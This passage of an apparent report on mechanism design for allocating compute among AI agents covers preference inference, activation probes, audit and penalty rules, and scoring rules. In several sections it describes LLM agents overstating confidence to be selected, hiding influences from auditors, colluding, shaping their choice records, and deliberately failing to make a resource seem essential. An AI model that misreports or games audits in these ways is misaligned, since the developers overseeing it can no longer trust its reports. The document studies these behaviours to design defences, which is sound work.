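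However, the value must stay the same throughout the period, which is doubtful for an agent that moves from task to task. Choosing the value with the smallest regret also doesn't correct for a fixed bidding habit. The earlier agent values a block at 5 and always bids 4 against rivals whose highest bid is uniform from 0 to 10. Its regret is 0.225 per round, because a bid of 2.5 would have earned more on average. If its value were 8, the same bids would have zero regret, so the developer would wrongly choose 8.

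### One bid, several explanations

In that example, a bid of 4 could come from an agent that values the block at 8 and bids optimally, one that values it at 5 and bids 80 per cent of that value, one that values it at 10 and bids 40 per cent, or one that always bids 4, whatever the block is worth to it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They describe an agent by a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. In the simplest case, the planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

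Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the developer can't identify what an agent wants by choosing the simplest explanation of its behavior. An agent that seeks profit and plans well behaves exactly like one that seeks losses and always does the opposite of what it wants. Describing the second takes only two more minus signs, so it is about as simple as the first. The explanation the developer wants, which separates real wants from real biases, is likely to be more complicated than one in which the agent's planning ignores rewards. This part of their argument is not a complete proof, because simplicity depends on the language of description, and they have to assume a "reasonable" one.

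Rewards, like fitted utilities, have no natural zero or unit, but prices in credits can set the scale. If the developer knows that the agent acts optimally, watching it in more situations will distinguish most of the reward functions that fit its behavior in the first few. But if the developer doesn't know how the agent errs, more observations may not help, because a different assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions can explain each new one.

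The developer therefore has to add assumptions that don't come from the behaviour itself. A common assumption, and roughly the one behind the logit model, is that mistakes are random and larger ones are rarer. Occasional mistakes then average out. But if an agent makes the same mistake every time, it shows up in the estimates as a preference, which is why a view with a longer description appeared to be valued more.

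Experiments can rule out particular explanations for a bid. Suppose the developer adds a second rival who also bids uniformly from 0 to 10. An optimal bidder with a value of 8 would raise its bid from 4 to 5.33, while an agent that bids 80 per cent of a value of 5 would stay at 4. The developer can also tell the agent what some items are worth and see how it bids on them. If it bids 4 for items it knows are worth 5, the developer can divide its other bids by 0.8 to estimate its values. This assumes that the agent bids the same way when it has to work out the value itself, which may not be true.

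### Looking inside the model

With an AI agent, unlike a person, the developer may be able to look beyond behaviour. A language model computes its answer through layers of numbers called activations, which might represent how good an option is before the model chooses. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested this with two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They offered each model pairs of tasks, such as mathematics problems or writing requests, let it choose which to complete, and fitted a utility to every task from its choices. They then trained a probe to predict a task's utility from a weighted sum of the model's activations as it finished reading the task.

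The probe's predictions for tasks it had not seen correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The correlations fell to 0.83 and 0.87 when the researchers held out entire topics. A probe might only recognise the subject of a task, so they trained another on a separate model that encodes only the text, and it did worse. They also changed the models' preferences by adding instructions such as "you adore cheese". The probe's scores for the affected tasks moved with the models' choices, with a correlation of about 0.95.

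The best evidence that the activations affect choice comes from experiments that changed them. Adding the probe's direction to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracting it for the other could move the chance of choosing a task from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

A developer could use such a probe to get a rough value for a task without asking the model for hundreds of choices. But the probe was trained on choices, so its scores reflect whatever drove them, including any consistent bias, and the scores are not in credits. A correlation of 0.87 also leaves about a quarter of the variation in utility unexplained. The scores also depend on the role the model is playing. When a prompt made Gemma act as an evil character, the probe rated harmful tasks above harmless ones, the reverse of its usual ranking. A platform normally can't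 use the probe on a customer's agent, because it can't read the agent's activations.

### Preferences that did not change effort

Accurately predicting an agent's choices may be of little help in predicting how it will act once it has its resources. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, whose fitted scales predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, also tested whether the preferred outcomes worked as rewards. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. They were told that a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving a number of people or animals, if their text was selected as the best. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models compared the two texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

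The texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Neither larger differences in utility nor letting the models reason before writing the essays changed the result.

The models could write better texts, and the judges could recognise them. Adding an instruction that stressed the importance of doing well produced texts that won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2 per cent. Promising to fund something harmful made the texts worse, and they won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against texts with no promised outcome.

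The last result shows that the models did not simply ignore the promises. But training teaches models to avoid helping with harmful projects, and a model could have learned this without weighing one good outcome against another. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fiction, or may have had no habit of working harder for a better cause. The experiment did not offer compute or credits, so it doesn't show that these would fail as rewards. It does show that a scale can predict choices very well without predicting effort. A developer who wants agents to care about credits should test whether credits change their work, rather than infer it from their stated preferences.

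The same paper cites an earlier study by Slama and colleagues with more mixed results. In that study, models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and some of their refusals, but had little or no clear effect on how well they did tasks. Preferences inferred from choices may therefore be best at predicting other choices.

### Choices made with the record in mind

An agent that knows the developer infers valuations from its choices may choose differently. Suppose the pair of resources is worth 10 to agent 1, and splitting the pair between agents 2 and 3 is worth 12 in total. The developer first offers the pair for sale at 13, then uses what it learns to allocate the resources for free over ten rounds. If agent 1 buys, it loses 3, but the developer concludes that the pair is worth at least 13 to agent 1 and gives it the pair in every round. Agent 1 gains 100 from those rounds, and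 welfare falls by 2 in each of them.

If the developer uses past choices to set prices instead, the agent has a reason to appear less interested. At a price of 9, agent 1 gains 1 per round. Suppose it refuses once, and the developer lowers the price to 6 for the next ten rounds. Agent 1 gives up 1, then gains 4 per round for a total of 40, compared with 11 if it had bought at 9 throughout. In both cases, the choice is good for the agent but doesn't show what the pair was worth to it in that round.

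A developer who updates its allocation automatically can have a similar problem. Hartline reviews results on learning algorithms that favour whatever has worked best on average so far. A player who knows this can behave one way for half of the rounds and then switch, and the algorithm will keep responding to the old average for a long time. In Hartline's example, this earns the player about 1 per round, although no fixed strategy, even a randomised one, could earn it more than 0 against an opponent that responds well.

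Other algorithms resist this trick because they evaluate each action using only the rounds in which they took it. When such an algorithm changes its action, it starts collecting fresh evidence about the new one. Hartline describes it as having no swap regret, and a player can't gain much more against it by switching than by openly committing to a fixed strategy. But this protection can take a long time to work, and it requires stronger conditions when players have private information, as agents do about their own values.

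The developer can weaken the link between an agent's choices and its own share, for example by basing the share on the choices of other agents with similar tasks. This works poorly if those agents are copies of the same model, because each copy may exaggerate to benefit the rest. The developer can also compare what an agent buys when told that the record counts with what it buys when told that it doesn't, but this works only if the agent believes what it is told. The simplest remedy is to keep charging in every round. If agent 1 had to pay 13 for the pair each time, it would lose 3 per round and have no reason to buy it even once.

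## Checking reported valuations against outcomes

An agent that knows how the developer uses its claims and purchases can adjust both. But it still has to do the task with the resources it gets, and the developer can compare the result with what the agent claimed.

### What the developer can verify

The developer can see whether a task succeeded and which resources the agent used. To measure productive value, it also needs to estimate what would have happened without part of the bundle, which it can do by rerunning the task with fewer resources. Suppose completing agent 1's task is worth 20 to the developer, and the agent claims that the pair of resources is worth 13. If the agent can't succeed without the pair, its claim implies a 65 per cent chance of success with it. If the true chance is 50 per cent, the pair's productive value is 10.

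Good overall results don't show that the reported valuations were true. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that language-model agents reached reasonable allocations in its experiments, but argues that a developer still has to compare each bid with the bidder's value.

A single failure also doesn't prove that a report was false. An agent that truthfully reports a 65 per cent chance of success fails 35 per cent of the time. Suppose the developer initially gives a 20 per cent probability to agent 1's true chance being 50 per cent rather than 65. One failure raises that probability only to 26 per cent. A single result can refute a report only if the report claimed certainty, as when agent 1 says it can't do anything with G alone and then finishes the task with G alone.

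As with response curves, reruns reduce the uncertainty slowly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, used reruns to check models' explanations of which parts of a prompt influenced their answers. They changed one part at a time, reran the model, and counted how often the answer changed. With their default of three reruns, the standard error of that frequency can be as high as 29 percentage points.

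Even a precise estimate doesn't show why a report was wrong, because an overconfident agent and a dishonest one can make the same claim. An agent may also be able to influence the check. For example, if agent 1 wants T to look essential, it can give up early whenever it has to work without T. The developer can make test runs look like ordinary work, but agent 1 would then have the same reason to give up early in both.

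### How large a penalty has to be

Checking every report is expensive, so a developer may check only some of them and penalise false ones. Suppose a false claim gains an agent 10, and the developer catches it with probability 0.1. A caught agent has to give back the gain and pay a penalty *F*. Lying then earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × *F* on average, so the penalty must be at least 90 to deter it. In general, for a gain *g* and a probability *p* of being caught,

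*F* ≥ *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

A penalty of 10 is enough if the developer catches half of all false claims, but it must be 990 if the developer catches only one in a hundred.

An agent can give back a tool seat more easily than processor hours it has already used. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020), a principal audits some of the agents competing for a scarce resource and gives the share of any agent caught misreporting to another agent. The principal can reassign the share only if it audits the agent before the agent uses the resource. Once the resource has been used, the developer has to charge the agent for what it gained.

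Errors in the check raise the penalty needed for deterrence and cause some honest agents to be penalised. Suppose the developer audits 10 per cent of winning claims, and the audit flags 80 per cent of false claims but also 20 per cent of true ones. Deterring a false claim that gains 10 then requires a flagged agent to lose a total of 10/(0.1 × 0.8) = 125, including the returned gain. An honest winner loses 2.5 on average, so an honest agent that would gain less than 2.5 from winning does better not to ask for the resource.

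Penalties also have limits. An agent can't pay 90 credits if it has only 40, and a penalty won't deter an agent whose training gave it no reason to avoid losing credits. *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (2017) studies agents that compete for one prize when the penalty for a false claim is limited. With many agents, the best rule is to shortlist every agent whose claim exceeds a threshold, plus a fraction of the others, and pick a winner from the shortlist at random. Agents then gain nothing by exaggerating beyond the threshold, and including some lower claims reduces the gain from exaggerating to reach it.

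### The favoured-agent rule

A developer that checks claims before allocating a resource may not need penalties. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, consider a principal that has one item to give away and can't charge for it. Each agent wants the item and privately knows how much the principal would gain by choosing that agent. The principal can check an agent's claim, which reveals the truth but reduces the principal's net gain.

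The best rule has a favoured agent and a threshold. The principal subtracts the cost of checking from each claim. The favoured agent gets the item without a check if every other agent's result is below the threshold. Otherwise, the principal checks the agent with the highest result, which may be the favoured agent, and gives it the item if its claim was true.

No agent can gain by lying. An agent that isn't favoured can win only by passing a check. The favoured agent wins without a check only when all the others are below the threshold, which its own claim doesn't affect. In all other cases, it also has to pass a check to win.

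If *t* is the principal's uncertain gain from giving the item to the favoured agent, and *c* is the cost of checking that agent, the best threshold is *t*\* − *c*, where *t*\* solves

E[*t*] = E[max(*t*, *t*\*)] − *c*.

At this threshold, the principal expects to do as well by giving the item to the favoured agent without a check as by paying for a check and giving it to the better agent.

Suppose agents A and B both want the processor block G, their values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 10, and each check uses up 0.8 of that value. If A is favoured, *t*\* is 4 and the threshold is 3.2. If B claims 3.9, A gets G without a check, since 3.9 − 0.8 is 3.1, which is below the threshold. If B claims 6 and A claims 3, the developer checks B. On average, this rule yields 6.08 after subtracting 0.8 for each check, compared with 5.87 if the developer always checks the higher claim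 and 5 if it always gives G to A unchecked. The rule avoids some checks by accepting some mistakes, so A still gets G if A's value is 1 and B's is 3.9.

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that no other rule does better on average. *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) gives a simpler proof that a threshold rule is optimal. All else equal, the principal should favour the agent that is more expensive to check, has a higher expected value, or has a less variable value. The favoured agent may still rarely win, and in one of the 2014 paper's examples it gets the item only slightly more than 1 per cent of the time.

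The principal also needs to know how the agents' values are distributed. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) studies what to do when the principal doesn't know this, and *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) derives a robust rule that uses an agent's mean value as the threshold.

The rule suits a developer that owns all the agents, because it doesn't involve payments. But it allocates a single item, so it doesn't cover agent 1's need for both G and T. It also assumes that a check reveals the truth, but a few reruns can't.

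### Dividing a limited number of audits

With many agents, the developer has to decide which claims to audit. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, analyse this for agents that know the audit policy and settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the principal. If a claim brings a benefit, an agent that makes it falsely expects to earn

benefit − (audit probability × penalty).

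Here the penalty includes the returned gain, so in the deterrence example it would be 100 rather than 90. Each agent compares its benefit from honesty with the most it could earn by lying. Agents whose honest benefit is above some cut-off therefore tell the truth, and those below it all make whichever false claim earns the most.

In one example, 100 agents can each claim low, medium or high priority, with benefits of 2, 6 and 10. The true priorities are low for 60 agents, medium for 30 and high for 10, and an agent caught lying loses 20. To minimise the largest gain from lying, the developer first audits high claims until a false high claim yields no more than a false medium one, then raises both audit rates together. With ten audits, it can check 40 per cent of high claims and 20 per cent of medium ones. A false claim of either kind then yields 2 on average, the same as an honest low claim.

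But the same ten audits fail if everyone lies. With 100 claims of high priority, the developer can check only 10 per cent of them, and a false claim earns 8. Even agents with medium priority do better by lying, so no agent has a reason to return to the truth. Das and colleagues show that this remains an equilibrium under any policy until the number of audits exceeds

number of agents × (highest benefit − second-highest benefit) / penalty for a false highest claim.

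In this example, the limit is 20 audits. With 21, the developer can announce that if it receives more high claims than it expects, it will use all its audits on them. A false claim would then earn only 5.8 when everyone claims high priority, so medium agents would prefer to tell the truth. The developer has to know how many high claims to expect, and the result assumes so many agents that a single report doesn't noticeably change the mix.

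If the developer doubles the penalty, it can halve the audit rates without changing the agents' incentives. Sometimes the developer should tolerate lies rather than audit enough to prevent them. In one of the paper's simulations, when most agents truly had the highest type, the best policy was to let every agent claim it, because enforcing the truth would have required too many audits.

These results rely on exact audits, and Das and colleagues leave noisy ones for future work. Noise can give an agent a reason to claim too little. In the setting that Zhang and colleagues study, an audited agent's penalty is the squared difference between its report and the rerun estimate, so even a truthful report is usually penalised. If the auditor checks parts of the prompt in proportion to their reported importance, the agent can avoid this penalty by reporting that the parts had no influence. A simulated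 agent that maximised its payoff did this for 36.9 per cent of the parts. When the auditor assigned a tenth of its audits without regard to the reports, about 98 per cent of reports were truthful.

When the audit rule changed, real language models also switched between hiding influences and reporting them truthfully, but mainly if the prompt listed the payoff of each possible report. An agent that wants compute has less reason to hide its needs, since it may lose the bundle if it does. Still, a developer that mostly audits high claims should also audit some claims chosen at random.

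### When a forecast also decides who is selected

The developer can ask for a probability of success instead of penalising false claims, and reward the agent using a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, 1 − (*r* − *y*)². Here *r* is the reported probability and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If an agent believes its chance of success is *q*, reporting *r* instead lowers its expected score by (*r* − *q*)². The agent therefore does best by reporting honestly, as long as it cares only about the score.

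It stops being best when the report also decides which agents get resources. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, show this for a platform that selects the agents with the highest reports. Suppose selection is worth *b* to an agent and the score has weight *η*. If overstating by *d* gets the agent selected, this pays whenever

*b* > *ηd*².

With a weight of 1 and a selection benefit of 0.05, an agent can gain by overstating its valuation by up to 0.22. A larger weight narrows this range, but an agent just below the cutoff can always gain by overstating slightly.

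Their proposed solution, Audited Pivot Scoring, pays agent *i*

*T*ᵢ = −*G*ᵢ − *P*ᵢ + (*z*ᵢ/*ε*ᵢ) · [*x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ + *ηS*(*r*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)].

*G*ᵢ is the benefit of selection, which the platform takes back. *P*ᵢ is the VCG charge, the loss that agent *i*'s presence causes the other agents according to their reports. The platform audits the outcome with probability *ε*ᵢ, regardless of the report, and *z*ᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. Dividing by *ε*ᵢ compensates for the outcomes it doesn't audit, so an agent audited one time in ten gets ten times the payment when it is audited. In the brackets, *x*ᵢ is the value of the agent's position, or 0 if the agent isn't selected, so *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ rewards selected agents for success. *S* is the Brier score.

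As in the VCG proof, the selection reward and the VCG charge together make the agent want the allocation that would be best if the other reports were true. The score makes the agent's exact belief its only best report. Without the score, any report that led to the same allocation would be equally good.

Suppose an agent believes its chance of success is 0.60, a rival reports 0.70, and there is one position with a value of 1. The agent considers reporting 0.75.

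| Payment rule | Gain from reporting 0.75 instead of 0.60 |
|---|---|
| Selection benefit of 0.05 plus score | 0.0275 |
| Compensated scoring: score only, with the selection benefit taken back | −0.0225 |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | −0.1225 |

Compensated scoring, which Zhou and colleagues credit to Boutilier, already makes honest reporting an agent's best strategy. Their rule increases the penalty for a lie that changes the allocation, adding the 0.10 that the allocation loses when the weaker agent wins.

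In the main experiment, six agents answered 200 web-search queries, and the platform selected two of them each time. The agents ran on two Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They first stated their confidence with nothing at stake, and the researchers used this as each agent's reference belief. When selection depended on a later report, agents raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on average, compared with being asked again. The table shows how many agents below the cutoff moved above it. In the last three rows, the agents could use a calculator that gave the expected payoff of each possible report.

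| Payment rule | Calculator | Crossed the cutoff | Same allocation as reference beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection benefit only | No | 95.8% | not reported |
| Selection benefit plus score | No | 51.6% | not reported |
| Selection benefit plus score | Yes | 75.3% | 0.0% |
| Compensated scoring | Yes | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | Yes | 0.8% | 85.5% |

The selection benefit in these experiments was 1, not 0.05, and the score also had a weight of 1, so almost any overstatement that got an agent selected was profitable, even with the score. Without a calculator, 48.4 per cent of agents stayed below the cutoff and missed this profit, perhaps because they hadn't worked it out. Agents crossed the cutoff more often with the calculator, which fits that explanation.

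The last two results are also less impressive because the agents had the calculator. It didn't mark the best report, but an agent only had to find the highest number in a list. The study doesn't report how the models would have behaved under either compensated rule without the calculator. The simpler rule reproduced the reference allocation more often, but Audited Pivot Scoring had a slightly better Brier score (0.403 versus 0.412, where lower is better).

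The new rule's advantage was clearer when a program chose the reports and the researchers added errors to its payoff calculations. With errors of 0.05, the program chose a report that changed the allocation in 11.2 per cent of cases under the new rule and 18.6 per cent under compensated scoring. Giving compensated scoring a larger score weight, so that typical payoffs covered the same range under both rules, lowered its rate only to 17.2 per cent.

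Auditing less often makes the payments much less predictable. At an audit rate of 10 per cent, their variance was 15.4 times as high as with full auditing in the web-search test and 30.1 times as high in a test of database diagnosis. The platform audited no agents in more than half of the rounds. A selected agent still pays the VCG charge every time, so it could run out of credits before it is audited and rewarded for its successes. Honest reporting may also no longer be the best strategy for a risk-averse agent.

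### What the guarantee assumes

The platform must know what selection is worth to each agent. When the true benefit differed from the platform's figure by 5 per cent, Audited Pivot Scoring reproduced the reference allocation in 46.5 per cent of cases and compensated scoring in about 15 per cent. Both reproduced it in every case when the figure was correct. Such an error is likely for an agent whose training rewarded finishing tasks, because the developer may not know how strongly the agent prefers to have more compute.

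Agents can also collude. In the example, the rival honestly reports 0.70, wins, and pays 0.60. If the losing agent lowers its report to 0.40, its expected score falls by 0.04, but the rival pays 0.20 less. The two could share the difference, and the allocation would look normal.

Zhou and colleagues also assume that agents care only about the current round, but an agent might accept a loss now if a good record would bring it more compute later. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) models a planner that repeatedly lends out one resource without charging for it, can audit after each allocation, and can learn only from audits how the agents' values are distributed. With repeated rounds, the developer can also penalize an agent caught misreporting by excluding it from later rounds.

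The study treats each outcome as either a success or a failure, and each agent's answer is fixed before it reports its confidence. This model would need another rule to handle partial success, such as a program that passes eight of ten tests. It also doesn't cover an agent that reports a low chance of success and then does poor work to make the report accurate.

Most importantly for dividing resources, a bundle's value depends on how much it improves an agent's chance of success, which the agent's confidence alone doesn't show. The coding agent in the earlier example was more likely than its rival to succeed with the block of compute, but the block added more value with the rival. The developer therefore needs two probabilities from each agent, one with the bundle and one without, and a single run can test only one of them. The platform in the study could check an unselected answer without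 giving the agent anything, but the developer can check whether an agent would have succeeded with a processor block only by letting it use one.

### An audit of the three-agent example

Suppose agent 1's task is worth 20, and the agent reports a 65 per cent chance of success with both G and T and no chance otherwise. The tasks of agents 2 and 3 are worth 10 each, and both agents report a 60 per cent chance with the resource they need and none without it. The developer could audit these reports as follows.

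1. Before asking, announce that a fixed share of tasks will be audited at random, whatever the agents claim, and explain how the results will affect their payments.

2. Ask for probabilities and multiply them by the value of each task. The reports then imply 13 for the pair and 6 each for G and T. On a platform, the task values have to come from the owners.

3. Work out which errors would change the allocation. Splitting the resources is worth 12 if agents 2 and 3 are right, so the pair should go to agent 1 only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. The reports from agents 2 and 3 matter too, since splitting would be worth only 10 if their true chances were 50 per cent.

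4. Compare the cost of testing with what is at stake. Distinguishing a 65 per cent success rate from a 50 per cent one, with about a 5 per cent risk of error either way, takes around 115 runs. If each run uses tokens worth 0.5, the test costs 57.5. Wrongly giving agent 1 the pair loses 2 each time, so the test pays for itself only if it prevents that mistake at least 29 times. For a single allocation, the developer should split the resources, which loses at most 1 if agent 1's report is accurate.

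5. If the test is worthwhile, run isolated copies of agent 1 on similar tasks with both resources. In 115 runs, 66 or fewer successes would count against the claim of 65 per cent. If the agent reports a different chance for each task, compare the sum of those chances with the number of successes.

6. Run a few more copies with only G or only T. One success would show that the pair isn't essential. Repeated failures would support agent 1's claim, but they could also mean that it isn't trying.

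7. If the claim of 65 per cent looks too high, ask new copies for their chances when they have nothing to gain from the answer. If they also say 65 per cent, agent 1 is probably overconfident, and the developer can correct its forecasts. If they say 50 per cent, the payment rule probably gives it a reason to exaggerate, so the developer should change the rule or penalise a poor record over many tasks.

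8. Keep auditing after any correction. If the developer starts counting a report of 65 per cent as 50, agent 1 can report 80.
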